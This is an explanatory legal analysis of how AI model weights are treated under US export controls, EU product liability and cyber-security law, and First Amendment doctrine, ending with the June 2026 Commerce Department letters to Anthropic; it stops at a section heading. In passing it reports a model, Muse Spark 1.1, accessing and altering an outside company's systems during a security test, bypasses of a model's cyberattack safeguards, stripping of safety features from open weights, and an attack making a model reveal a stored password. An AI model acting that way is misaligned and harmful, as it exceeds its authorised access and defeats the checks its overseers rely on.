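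Neither the definition of source code nor that of object code fits a bare weights file, which isn't in executable form and is hardly a "convenient expression" of anything. The rule covers only technology and source code, so if weights were software but not source code, the engineer could open the file without a licence, whether or not the weights counted as object code. Sending the file to India would still be an export.

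If weights are classified as software, existing entries for software "specially designed" for listed equipment could also cover some of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats software for use in or with a listed item as specially designed unless one of several releases applies. One release covers software developed for general purposes, with no particular equipment in mind, if documents from the time of development show this. A chatbot's developer could probably meet that condition, but a manufacturer that trained a small network to control a listed chipmaking machine could not.

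The test for technology is narrower than the test for software. The small network could be controlled as software simply because its developer made it for that machine, but to be controlled as technology it would have to be specifically responsible for the machine's controlled performance. Classifying weights as software would therefore affect industrial networks more than chatbots.

An exporter of listed software may also be able to use License Exception TSU. The terms appear in eCFR's *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations. They differ between software and technology:

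| Situation | If weights are software | If weights are technology |
|---|---|---|
| Running equipment already cleared for export | The minimum needed to operate it, in object code | The minimum needed to install, operate, maintain or repair it |
| Sending a new version to the same recipient | Corrections of errors that add no capability | Revised copies with purely editorial changes |
| Selling to the public | Mass-market software, to most countries | No equivalent provision |
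| Access for full-time foreign staff at US universities | Source code, under conditions; object code needs no exception | Allowed under the same conditions |

The provision on errors would be hard to apply to a model, because further training seldom changes only one behaviour. If the company retrains its model to stop it giving wrong drug doses and the new version also writes better code, the update resembles a bug fix but has arguably enhanced the model's functions.

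The mass-market provision could matter more. It covers software sold from stock at retail without restriction, if the user can install it without much help from the supplier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Technology and Software Notes* include electronic sales, which fits paid downloads. The provision could therefore exempt weights from control if anyone may buy them, even if they are not "published" because buyers may not pass them on. A small model sold for use on a laptop might qualify. The example model probably wouldn't, since few buyers could install a terabyte of weights across several specialised machines unaided.

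### The 2020 control on image-analysis software

BIS has listed a software product with a neural network in its description. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) put certain mapping software into 0D521, the temporary number for software. The entry covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type often used for images, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds. (A point cloud is a set of data points that models a surface.) The software had to do all of the following:

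1. Give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, and extracting examples of them.
2. Make the positive examples more uniform in scale, colour and rotation.
3. Train the network to detect the object from positive and negative examples.
4. Use the trained network to find the object in images by matching its rotational pattern.

The trained network appears only in the last item, as something the software uses. A file of trained weights has no graphical interface and trains nothing, so it would not have met the description on its own. The software could also meet the description before any customer had trained a network with it. The entry is weak evidence that BIS regards weights as software, because it regulates a neural-network product without classifying the weights.

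Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and BIS decided applications case by case. The only licence exception was for US government agencies, so TSU was not available. BIS could presumably write a similar limit into any future entry for weights.

The control was narrow. Berkeley Lab's *Issuance of Export Control Regulations*, guidance for staff at the US national laboratory, stressed that the control applied to the software and not to the technology for developing it. *Artificial Intelligence Software Controlled for Export Including to Foreign National Employees*, an alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, concluded that software missing any one of the criteria was probably outside the entry. As the alert's title indicates, companies also had to consider employees who were foreign nationals, because the deemed-export rule applied to the source code.

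SPIE, the professional society for optics and photonics, still objected in *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* that BIS had left several key terms undefined, including "deep convolutional neural network" and "rotational pattern".

A temporary listing lasts a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can extend it twice if the United States has proposed the control to a multilateral body. The United States proposed this control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export lists. According to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the pandemic kept the group from meeting formally in 2020 and limited its discussions in 2021. BIS extended the control twice, until 6 January 2023. A further extension would have required a published finding by a senior Commerce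 official that it served national security or foreign policy.

CustomsMobile's *Items Classified Under ECCNS 0A521, 0B521, 0C521, 0D521 and 0E521*, a copy of the table from June 2026, still contains the entry. It gives January 2023 as the date when the software becomes EAR99, and its list of amendments ends in January 2022. The control therefore appears to have lapsed on that date. (The same table still includes an epoxy whose date passed in 2016, so an entry's presence there doesn't show that the control is active.)

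### Product liability in the EU

European product law classifies software for other purposes, including deciding who pays when a product injures someone. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable if the injured person proves the defect, the damage and the link between them, without requiring proof of carelessness. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones.

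According to a European Parliament summary, the directive extends the definition of "product" to software and digital manufacturing files. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024), a chart from a privacy professionals' association, lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems as products. The example company's hosted chatbot can therefore be a product even though its customers never receive the weights.

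It is less certain whether downloadable weights count as software, because the directive doesn't define the term. Recital 13, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, lists operating systems, firmware, applications and AI systems as examples of software, but doesn't mention weights. It says that software can cause damage through its execution, and that information is not a product, which excludes the content of media files and e-books, as well as "mere source code".

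A developer could compare a bare weights file to source code, since both do nothing until someone processes them further. An injured person could answer that weights directly determine what a machine does, unlike the content of an e-book, which causes harm only when a reader acts on it.

The directive treats digital manufacturing files, which hold the information a 3D printer or lathe needs to make an object, as products, so data that control a machine can be products. But it lists these files separately from software, which could mean either that all such data are products or that only the kinds it names are. The second reading seems slightly better for a bare weights file, though a court could reasonably choose the first.

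The uncertainty matters less once the weights are built into a product. Suppose a firm in Lyon uses the example model in an app that advises patients on medication, and a wrong answer injures one of them. The app is software, and the firm is its manufacturer. The firm could hardly escape liability by arguing that the error came from the weights, because the directive's definition of a component includes intangible items. If it bought the weights from the Californian company, the patient might also try to sue that company as the maker of a defective component.

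The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Recital 14 describes this as software whose source code is openly shared and which users can freely use, modify and redistribute. Weights fit this description awkwardly because, if they are software, their source code might be the training code and data, which many developers of open-weight models keep private. A university that posts weights for free should still be outside the directive, which covers only products supplied commercially.

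The exclusion does not cover software that a company supplies for a price. It also does not cover software supplied in exchange for personal data, unless the data are used only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. If a manufacturer builds free, non-commercial software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for defects in the software and the original developer is not, so the firm in Lyon would bear the risk alone.

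### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software on the EU market. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026.

Prighter's *General Provisions*, a reproduction of the Act's opening articles, defines software as the part of an electronic information system "which consists of computer code". Software components that a supplier places on the market separately also count. The more natural reading of "computer code" is instructions, which would exclude a bare weights file for much the same reason as under the US rules. A broader reading, covering anything in digital form that makes a system work, would include weights, but also fonts and maps.

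A package of weights and an inference program is software, whether or not the weights alone count as a program. An app that contains a model is also software, and its manufacturer has to secure the whole product. That would include protecting it against attacks through the model, such as a message that makes the model output a stored password.

The Act can also cover weights that never leave the developer's servers, even if it doesn't cover a bare file of weights on a public website. It covers remote data processing that the manufacturer designs, or has others design, if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. If the Californian company sells a phone app that sends questions to its own model, the processing on its servers falls within the Act. If an unrelated firm's app uses the same model through a general cloud service, recital 12 suggests that the processing falls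 outside the Act, because the app's maker isn't responsible for designing the service.

Recital 6 calls for Commission guidance on the Act's scope, including remote data processing and the effect on open-source developers. In recital 17, the drafters praise "software and data" that people share openly, but recital 18 defines free and open-source software by its source code and a licence granting all rights to use, modify and redistribute it. The drafters evidently distinguished data from software, which is a small point in favour of leaving bare weights out.

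The manufacturer's duties apply to open-source software only when someone supplies it commercially. Signs of commercial supply include charging a price, requiring personal data for unrelated purposes, and offering a platform through which the manufacturer sells other services. Neither regular releases nor financial support from companies that use the software is enough on its own. A component intended for other manufacturers' products counts as commercially supplied only if its original maker monetises it.

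Suppose the Californian company posts its model with inference code under a fully open licence. If it makes no money from the release, the manufacturer's duties don't apply. If it released the model mainly to bring customers to its paid hosting platform, a regulator could argue that it is monetising the model. A foundation that maintains the package over a long period for commercial users might be an "open-source software steward", with lighter duties and no right to put the CE mark on the product. If the licence forbids use by large competitors, the package isn't open-source software under this definition, even though anyone can download it.

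## Published weights: why open release ends US export control

Once anyone can download a set of weights, it mostly doesn't matter to a US exporter whether they are technology or software, because publication takes both outside the EAR. A developer can charge for the download and still count as having published the weights under the US export rules, whereas under the EU's product rules a lot depends on whether the release is commercial.

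### What counts as published

Under section 734.7 of the EAR (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), unclassified technology or software is published once someone has released it to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include subscriptions open to any buyer, public libraries, open conferences and public websites. A manuscript or "computer-readable dataset" can also count as published before its release, if its author intends to publish it and sends it to certain people, such as co-authors, journal editors or conference organisers.

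So anyone must be able to get the item, and whoever gets it must be free to pass it on. It doesn't matter how capable a model is or how many operations went into training it. When the example company puts its model on a public website and lets people redistribute it, the EAR no longer require a licence for that file, whether the next copy goes to Ireland, India or Iran. (Treasury sanctions are separate law and can still forbid dealings with particular people.)

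The exclusion covers only what the company has released. Its training code, internal test results and later versions of the model stay subject to the EAR until it publishes them too.

### One customer or the whole world

Under 4E091, the example company would have needed a licence, which it was very unlikely to get, to send its closed weights to a firm headquartered in Singapore. If it had posted the weights on a public website instead, that firm and anyone in China could have downloaded them, and nobody would have needed a licence. The difference is smaller in December 2026 because most closed weights now fall into EAR99, but a private sale to a company in Iran would still need a licence, unlike a public release.

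Critics call this a paradox or a loophole. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likens it to restricting "access to the factory while the blueprints are posted online". If the aim is to keep weights from the wrong people, publication is the worst case, because it gives them to everyone and can't be undone. Yet the law is stricter about a single private transfer. A developer refused a licence could also avoid the restriction by publishing. Few would, because they would be giving away their product, but a company that makes its money from chips or cloud computing has less to lose.

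The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) heard a version of this complaint long before it tried to control weights. One commenter on its 2015 proposal called internet posting a "loophole", because the site might be obscure and the rule set no minimum posting time. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS replied in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that published technology and software are not subject to the EAR, and that its definition was substantially the same as the one in the multilateral export-control regimes.

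The defence is partly practical, because requiring a licence to export copies of a file that is already public would burden honest exporters and stop nobody else. That is a good reason not to control weights once they are public, but it doesn't explain why the first posting should not need a licence.

Defenders of leaving published weights uncontrolled rely on the benefits of openness. BIS made this case in 2025, when it left published weights out of 4E091. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, considering only the risks that open weights add to those AI would pose anyway. According to Akin's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency advised against restricting open weights "at this time" and recommended continued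 monitoring. An article in Just Security adds that developers could comply with export controls on open models only by checking who their users are, which would end open access. It also points out that such controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

These arguments depend on how dangerous the best open model is, so they could support a different answer for a future model. Section 734.7 makes good sense for secrets, which need no protection once everyone knows them, but much less sense for 4E091, whose purpose was to keep a capability out of foreign hands.

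### Forms, licences and leaks

Many developers require people to fill in a form before downloading weights. If the form asks only for a name and an email address and everyone who completes it gets access, the weights are probably published, since the definition accepts subscriptions open to anyone. They are probably not published if an employee reads each form and turns some people down, because the company is then choosing who gets the file. Requiring users to promise not to share the file would also put the weights outside the definition.

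Blocking whole countries is harder to judge. A developer that blocks downloads from China has arguably stopped offering the weights to "the public". The weights would then be subject to the EAR again, and the developer would have to consider the licence rules for all other recipients. But if it lets people repost the file elsewhere, the block restricts very little, and BIS would have a weak case for calling the weights unpublished.

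Open-weight licences often restrict how people may use a model. Meta's Llama licences ban a list of uses and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. Weights under such a licence are probably still "published", because the US export control definition of that term concerns restrictions on "further dissemination", and these terms limit use.

A licence that forbids giving the file to certain people is more likely to keep the weights under export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that copyright protections don't count as restrictions on further dissemination, but the developer may not own a copyright in the weights, because a training run produced the numbers and no person wrote them. Without a copyright, the ban is only a contract term, and it looks very much like a restriction that does count.

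Weights that go only to approved researchers are not published, however many researchers receive them. The definition does cover material sent to "researchers conducting fundamental research", but only if the sender intends to make it public. A developer that sends its model to forty university laboratories a month before a planned release therefore has a decent argument that the weights are already published, provided that weights count as a dataset or as "some other representation of knowledge".

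Limited releases can also leak. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. The definition doesn't specify who must publish or whether they need the right to do so. When a commenter raised this in the 2015 consultation, the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the definition doesn't appear to address posting by someone other than the rightful owner, and left such cases to "other laws and regulations".

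On a literal reading of the EAR, then, a thief can publish stolen weights. The thief may already have broken export law by sending controlled weights abroad before posting them, and the owner can sue for theft of trade secrets, but a stranger who downloads the file afterwards has a published item. The EAR also forbid dealing in an item known to have been exported illegally. That prohibition covers only items subject to the EAR, which published weights are not, so it applies only if the stolen weights don't count as published. BIS could insist that nobody can publish what they had no right to release, although nothing in the text requires this. If the thief only sells copies to a few chosen buyers, the weights remain unpublished on any reading.

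Fine-tuning an open model produces new weights. If weights count as technology or software at all, the new ones are subject to the EAR as long as they are unpublished, while the original weights stay outside it. If the developer keeps its changes in a small separate file, only that file is unpublished, and a foreign customer can download the rest. A note to the former entry 4E091 exempted closed fine-tunes of open models unless the added training was substantial. Now that the entry is gone, a law firm's private contract-drafting model is ordinarily EAR99.

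### Whether the first posting needs a licence

Weights become published only when the public can get them. If the example company uploads its file to a server in Ireland on Monday night and opens the page to the public on Tuesday morning, the weights are abroad but unpublished for a few hours. Under a strict reading, Monday's upload could be an export that needs a licence, at least while an entry like 4E091 is in force.

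The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't seem to require government approval before publication. One commenter on its 2015 proposal observed that the definition "suggests" that releasing technology subject to the Export Administration Regulations removes it from those regulations, and BIS confirmed that published items are not subject to them. The State Department was then revising its separate rules for military items, and had proposed that people get government approval before putting technical data in the public domain. Thirty commenters wrote to BIS to oppose that provision, and BIS replied that its own definition had no corresponding provision.

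Older BIS guidance supports the same conclusion. *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* states that a researcher needs no licence for a paper due for publication, even to send it to the editors of a foreign journal beforehand. Requiring a licence to upload weights that become public the next morning would be hard to reconcile with that advice. A cautious developer can avoid the question by uploading to a server in the United States.

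Advance copies are a more realistic problem. Developers often give weights to chip makers and hosting companies a few days before release, so that the model runs properly on release day. A hosting company in India isn't a journal editor or a conference organiser, and it may not be doing research. If 4E091 had been in force, sending that company an advance copy would apparently have needed a licence, with a presumption of denial, even though it could have downloaded the weights freely a few days later.

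### Encryption software and gun files

Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations (eCFR) lists two exceptions to the rule that publication ends export control. BIS could use either as a template if it ever wanted to keep control of published weights.

Encryption software under ECCN 5D002 is an exception. It stays subject to the EAR after publication unless it meets the conditions in section 742.15(b). A developer who posts the source code of standard encryption now has nothing more to do. One who posts "non-standard" cryptography must email the web address, or a copy of the code, to BIS and a second government office, but doesn't have to wait for permission. Once the source code qualifies, publicly available object code made from it is also not subject to the EAR.

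An older distinction survives alongside these conditions. As the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in 2016, encryption source code printed in a book is not subject to the EAR, while the same code in electronic form can be. The obvious explanation is that people read books and computers run files, although a patient typist could turn one into the other. For weights the distinction would be almost comic. At 5,000 numbers to a page, the example model would fill

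(5 × 10¹¹) ÷ 5,000 = 10⁸ pages

or a hundred million pages, and nobody would learn anything by reading them.

The other exception, which BIS added in 2020, covers files for making firearms. It applies to software or technology that someone posts online in a form "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool or a 3D printer that can then make the gun or its frame. This exception is the closer parallel to weights because it depends on what a machine can do with the file, not what a person could learn from it, and a weights file is ready for an inference program in much the same way.

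A notice rule like the one for encryption would require whoever releases weights to notify the government, but would not let the government stop the release. A rule like the one for firearms could require a licence for the posting itself, but only if BIS also put weights back on the control list, since an EAR99 item needs no licence for most destinations. That rule would also invite a First Amendment challenge like those against the encryption controls in the 1990s.

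### What the courts held about code

Those controls once required a licence to post encryption source code on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper about it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing system was therefore a *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The panel found the system unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, some decisions had no firm deadline and applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court.

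The panel didn't decide that all software is expressive, and it expressed no opinion on object code. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, the government relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never produced a decision. *Bernstein* therefore isn't binding precedent, though it is famous and often persuasive.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people also can't read. But it added that courts should consider what code does as well as what it expresses, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

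In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the publisher of a hacker magazine posted a program that unscrambled DVDs. The Second Circuit held that computer programs can be speech even though a computer is needed to carry out their instructions. It still upheld an order that stopped the magazine from posting the program, because the law targeted what the program did to DVDs and not the ideas in it. The government had to meet only *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires that a rule serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and that it not burden much more speech than necessary.

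Corley lost even though the court accepted that code is speech. A developer could likewise persuade a court that weights are speech and still lose.

### Whether weights are speech

One argument that they are runs as follows:

1. Creating and sharing information is speech.
2. Weights contain information, which training has drawn from a vast amount of human writing.
3. Someone who posts weights shares that information with other people.
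4. It makes no difference that those people need a computer to get at it.
5. A rule that requires a licence to post weights is therefore a rule that requires a licence to speak.

The Supreme Court more or less stated the first premise in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacy records, and *Corley* supports the fourth. The argument is weakest at the step from the second premise to the third, because the developer usually can't say what information a weights file contains, and the people who download it mostly want a working tool.

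Some writers avoid this problem by starting from what the model produces. One essay in Lawfare argues that language models are "models of expressive activity" and so have a clear claim to be pure speech. Restrictions on them would then face *strict scrutiny*, the most demanding test. The essay concedes that this is contestable. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech, not conduct. Even if that is right, a weights file is a means of producing speech, so regulating it is a step removed from regulating the output. That step may be small, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use.

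The opposing argument starts from the code cases:

1. Courts protected source code because people use it to express ideas to each other.
2. People don't use weights that way. Weights mainly make a machine work.
3. Something that mainly makes a machine work isn't speech just because it consists of symbols.
4. Posting weights is therefore not speech in general, although it might be in a particular case.

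Rozenshtein (2024) makes an argument of this kind in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, saying that weights function primarily as "machine-readable instructions". The phrase fits poorly with the EAR's definition of a program, since a weights file lists no instructions. But the argument doesn't depend on the phrase, because data that only a machine can use would be just as unlike conversation between programmers.

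The second premise is mostly true, but researchers do study weights to work out how models reach their answers, and one might publish an altered set to demonstrate a finding. Rozenshtein denies only a *general* right, which allows for such exceptions. The first premise fits *Bernstein* and *Junger* better than *Corley*, where the court was readier to treat programs as speech and still allow the restriction.

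*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* challenges the argument from outputs. If ChatGPT names Paul as the best Beatle, everyone at OpenAI may disagree, so the answer is hard to understand as a message from one human to another. The article doesn't claim that weights and outputs are wholly outside the First Amendment.

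When a company releases a bare weights file as a product, the argument against protecting it as speech seems stronger than the argument for it, because the courts' reasons for protecting source code hardly apply. The argument against protection is much weaker when the file comes with its code, documentation and a research paper, because a licensing rule broad enough to delay the whole package would restrict some material that is plainly speech.

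### Licensing with safeguards

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that although it is unclear whether weights are speech, any system that licenses them should carry First Amendment protections.

The classic list of protections comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, the censor must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike the speaker. Under *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a content-neutral permit system needs clear standards and access to the courts but not the full *Freedman* procedure. The government would presumably argue that a threshold based on the number of training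 operations is also content-neutral.

Existing export licensing would do badly by these standards. The statute behind the EAR exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency in court, which is similar to one of the faults the *Bernstein* panel found. If BIS simply added weights to the control list and required a licence to publish them, it would be regulating publication through a system designed for machine tools.

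Vagle's approach is attractive because a system without safeguards could collapse entirely if weights turn out to be speech. If they turn out not to be, the safeguards will have taken the government some time and paperwork. But the short deadline is a drawback here. A court can still restrict a film that a film board let through by missing its deadline, whereas an agency that misses its deadline on a dangerous model lets through a file that nobody can recall, perhaps before its evaluators have finished their tests. A longer deadline for the most capable models might be defensible, although no court has approved one.

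*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government with a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. In addition to free speech protections, *Loper Bright* (2024) constrains agencies because it ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. BIS would now have a harder time stretching an old law to cover open release, and a new statute from Congress would be safer.

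### Where controls can still work

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who now works on AI policy at the Law Reform Institute, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at "the right chokepoints", meaning things that users of a published model still have to get from someone else.

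Chips are an obvious candidate. On chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the example model's weights would need

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, so 13 chips

and the quantised version would need 4, leaving aside the memory for the computation itself. Chip controls can therefore hold back a company that wants to serve millions of people or train the model much further. They are a poor way to stop a small group that needs only one working copy.

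Skilled help can also remain controlled after a model's weights are published. If a foreign laboratory asks an American engineer to adapt a published model for weapons work, the engineer's unpublished know-how can still be controlled technology. The EAR also restrict support by US persons for certain foreign weapons and military-intelligence activities, in some cases even when the item involved is outside the regulations.

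An article in Just Security argues that information can count as controlled technology whether a person or an AI wrote it, so a model's output may also be controlled. It describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute, with help from an expert on military export rules, assessed whether public frontier models could produce information that those rules would likely control. The institute concluded that the concern isn't hypothetical. Publishing a model's weights doesn't obviously publish every text it could write, so an engineer who gets a detailed production method from an open model and emails it abroad may be exporting technology. The engineer could reply that anyone with the same model could get the same answer, but that argument is weaker if the answer took weeks of expert prompting than if it came from one simple question. Enforcement would be difficult because someone running the model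 on their own computer leaves no record with the developer.

### The US proposals of 2026

The political argument intensified after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, describes the dispute as less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it. Some US administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, these would have been retaliation for "adversarial distillation", the alleged training of Chinese models on the output of closed American ones. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it almost certain that the administration would put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, BIS's list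 of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply.

Export law is a poor tool for banning the use of published foreign weights. An American who downloads Kimi K3 is importing it, and the Entity List restricts what people send to a listed company. Listing Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, could cut it off from American chips and unpublished technology without making it illegal to use the weights it has already published. A ban on use would need another legal power, such as the Commerce Department's rules on technology from foreign adversaries.

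Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign at first, but OpenAI and Google joined a few days later (Masnick 2026, *open weights*). MacCarthy reports that by mid-August the administration had a voluntary safety review for new models, which apparently left out open-weight ones.

MacCarthy opposes banning open models as a class but thinks they should go through the same review as closed ones. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 accessed an outside company's systems and altered them, and Meta planned to release the weights of the model's successor. MacCarthy thinks it would make no sense to exempt the successor from testing just because anyone will be able to download it.

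Opponents reply that users can strip the safety features out of open weights, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can remove them from closed models too, by fine-tuning or distillation. That is only partly convincing, because fine-tuning a closed model happens on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for abuse and block it. A better reason for reviewing open models is that tests can reveal what a model can do, which matters more if users can remove its safety features.

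An effective review also needs a way to keep failed models out of use. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American users. MacCarthy points out that most people get open models through platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. Enforcing a ban through these companies would probably keep a banned model out of ordinary business. It would do less to stop a hostile government or a group with its own machines. MacCarthy accepts that facilities outside US jurisdiction are the real gap and proposes cooperation with China to close it.

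Congress has moved in two directions. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The later bills concern safety. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of theirs on 19 November, in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, followed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two others:

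| Proposal | Main power over releases | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test models before deployment; the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models need approval before release | New Senate bill from Adam Schiff |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations verify models; the government can block dangerous ones | Revised House bill from Lori Trahan, with no binding federal safety standards |

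None of these bills is law, and any that Congress hasn't passed when the new members take their seats in January 2027 will lapse. The SAFE AI Act's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. A power to block releases would affect open-weight developers more than closed ones, if the final text covers both, because a regulator can order a developer to switch off a closed model after release but can act effectively on an open model only before the first download.

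## Access as export: the US letters to Anthropic in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for everyone, within hours of a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence before any foreign person received either model. Almost none of the people who lost access had ever held the weights. They typed questions to models running on Anthropic's servers and got text back, and US export officials had for years told companies that using software this way was not an export.

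### Export, release and deemed export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines an *export* as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", such as mailing a hard drive or emailing a file to Toronto. The definition also includes the *deemed export*, the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS classifies deemed exports by the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

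A *foreign person* is roughly any individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. Shipping an item from one foreign country to another is a *reexport*, and handing it to a new user within a foreign country is a *transfer (in-country)*.

Whether access counts as an export depends largely on the meaning of *release*. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection "reveals" technology or source code, or when someone exchanges technology or source code with a foreign person in speech or writing. Using a password or decryption key to cause a release requires the same authorisation as exporting the material. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily a release, and that "potential access"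 isn't one because it reveals nothing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay about the letter of 12 June, relies heavily on that explanation.

If weights are technology, BIS would very likely call it a release when the Indian engineer in San Francisco opens the example model's weights file. A foreign colleague who has a badge for the building but no login has at most potential access. A customer in Delhi who asks the model to plan a holiday gets a list of hotels. The computer used the weights to write the list, but the customer can't recover any weights from it.

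### From shutdown to withdrawal

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the first letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Anthropic had to apply for a licence until further notice before any export, reexport or transfer of either model, including deemed exports, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply, but gave no reason for the restrictions.

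That sentence is about exporting the models and doesn't contain the word "access". Anthropic could perhaps have argued that it covered only the weights, and kept serving customers without moving them. Few companies would have risked criminal penalties by relying on that reading. Anthropic described the letter as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals. Lutnick's second letter supports this broader reading, because in it he decided which partners could "access" Mythos 5.

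The government worried that people could bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Officials reportedly heard this from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic says the bypass technique was narrow and turned up a few minor flaws that the government already knew about. *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* (Tech Policy Press) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this.

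Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it cut off everyone "to ensure compliance", as quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models at the time, also lost access.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Albergotti and Smith report that the list covered more than a hundred US institutions. The exemption applied only to Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the restrictions on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could apparently work on Mythos 5 without a licence but not on Fable 5, the weaker version Anthropic had made for the general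 public.

A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that the requirement had lasted eighteen days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July. Miller quotes Lutnick's public explanation that BIS had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. This explanation concerns risk rather than legal power, so it leaves Commerce free to send a similar letter to another developer.

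### What the letter classified

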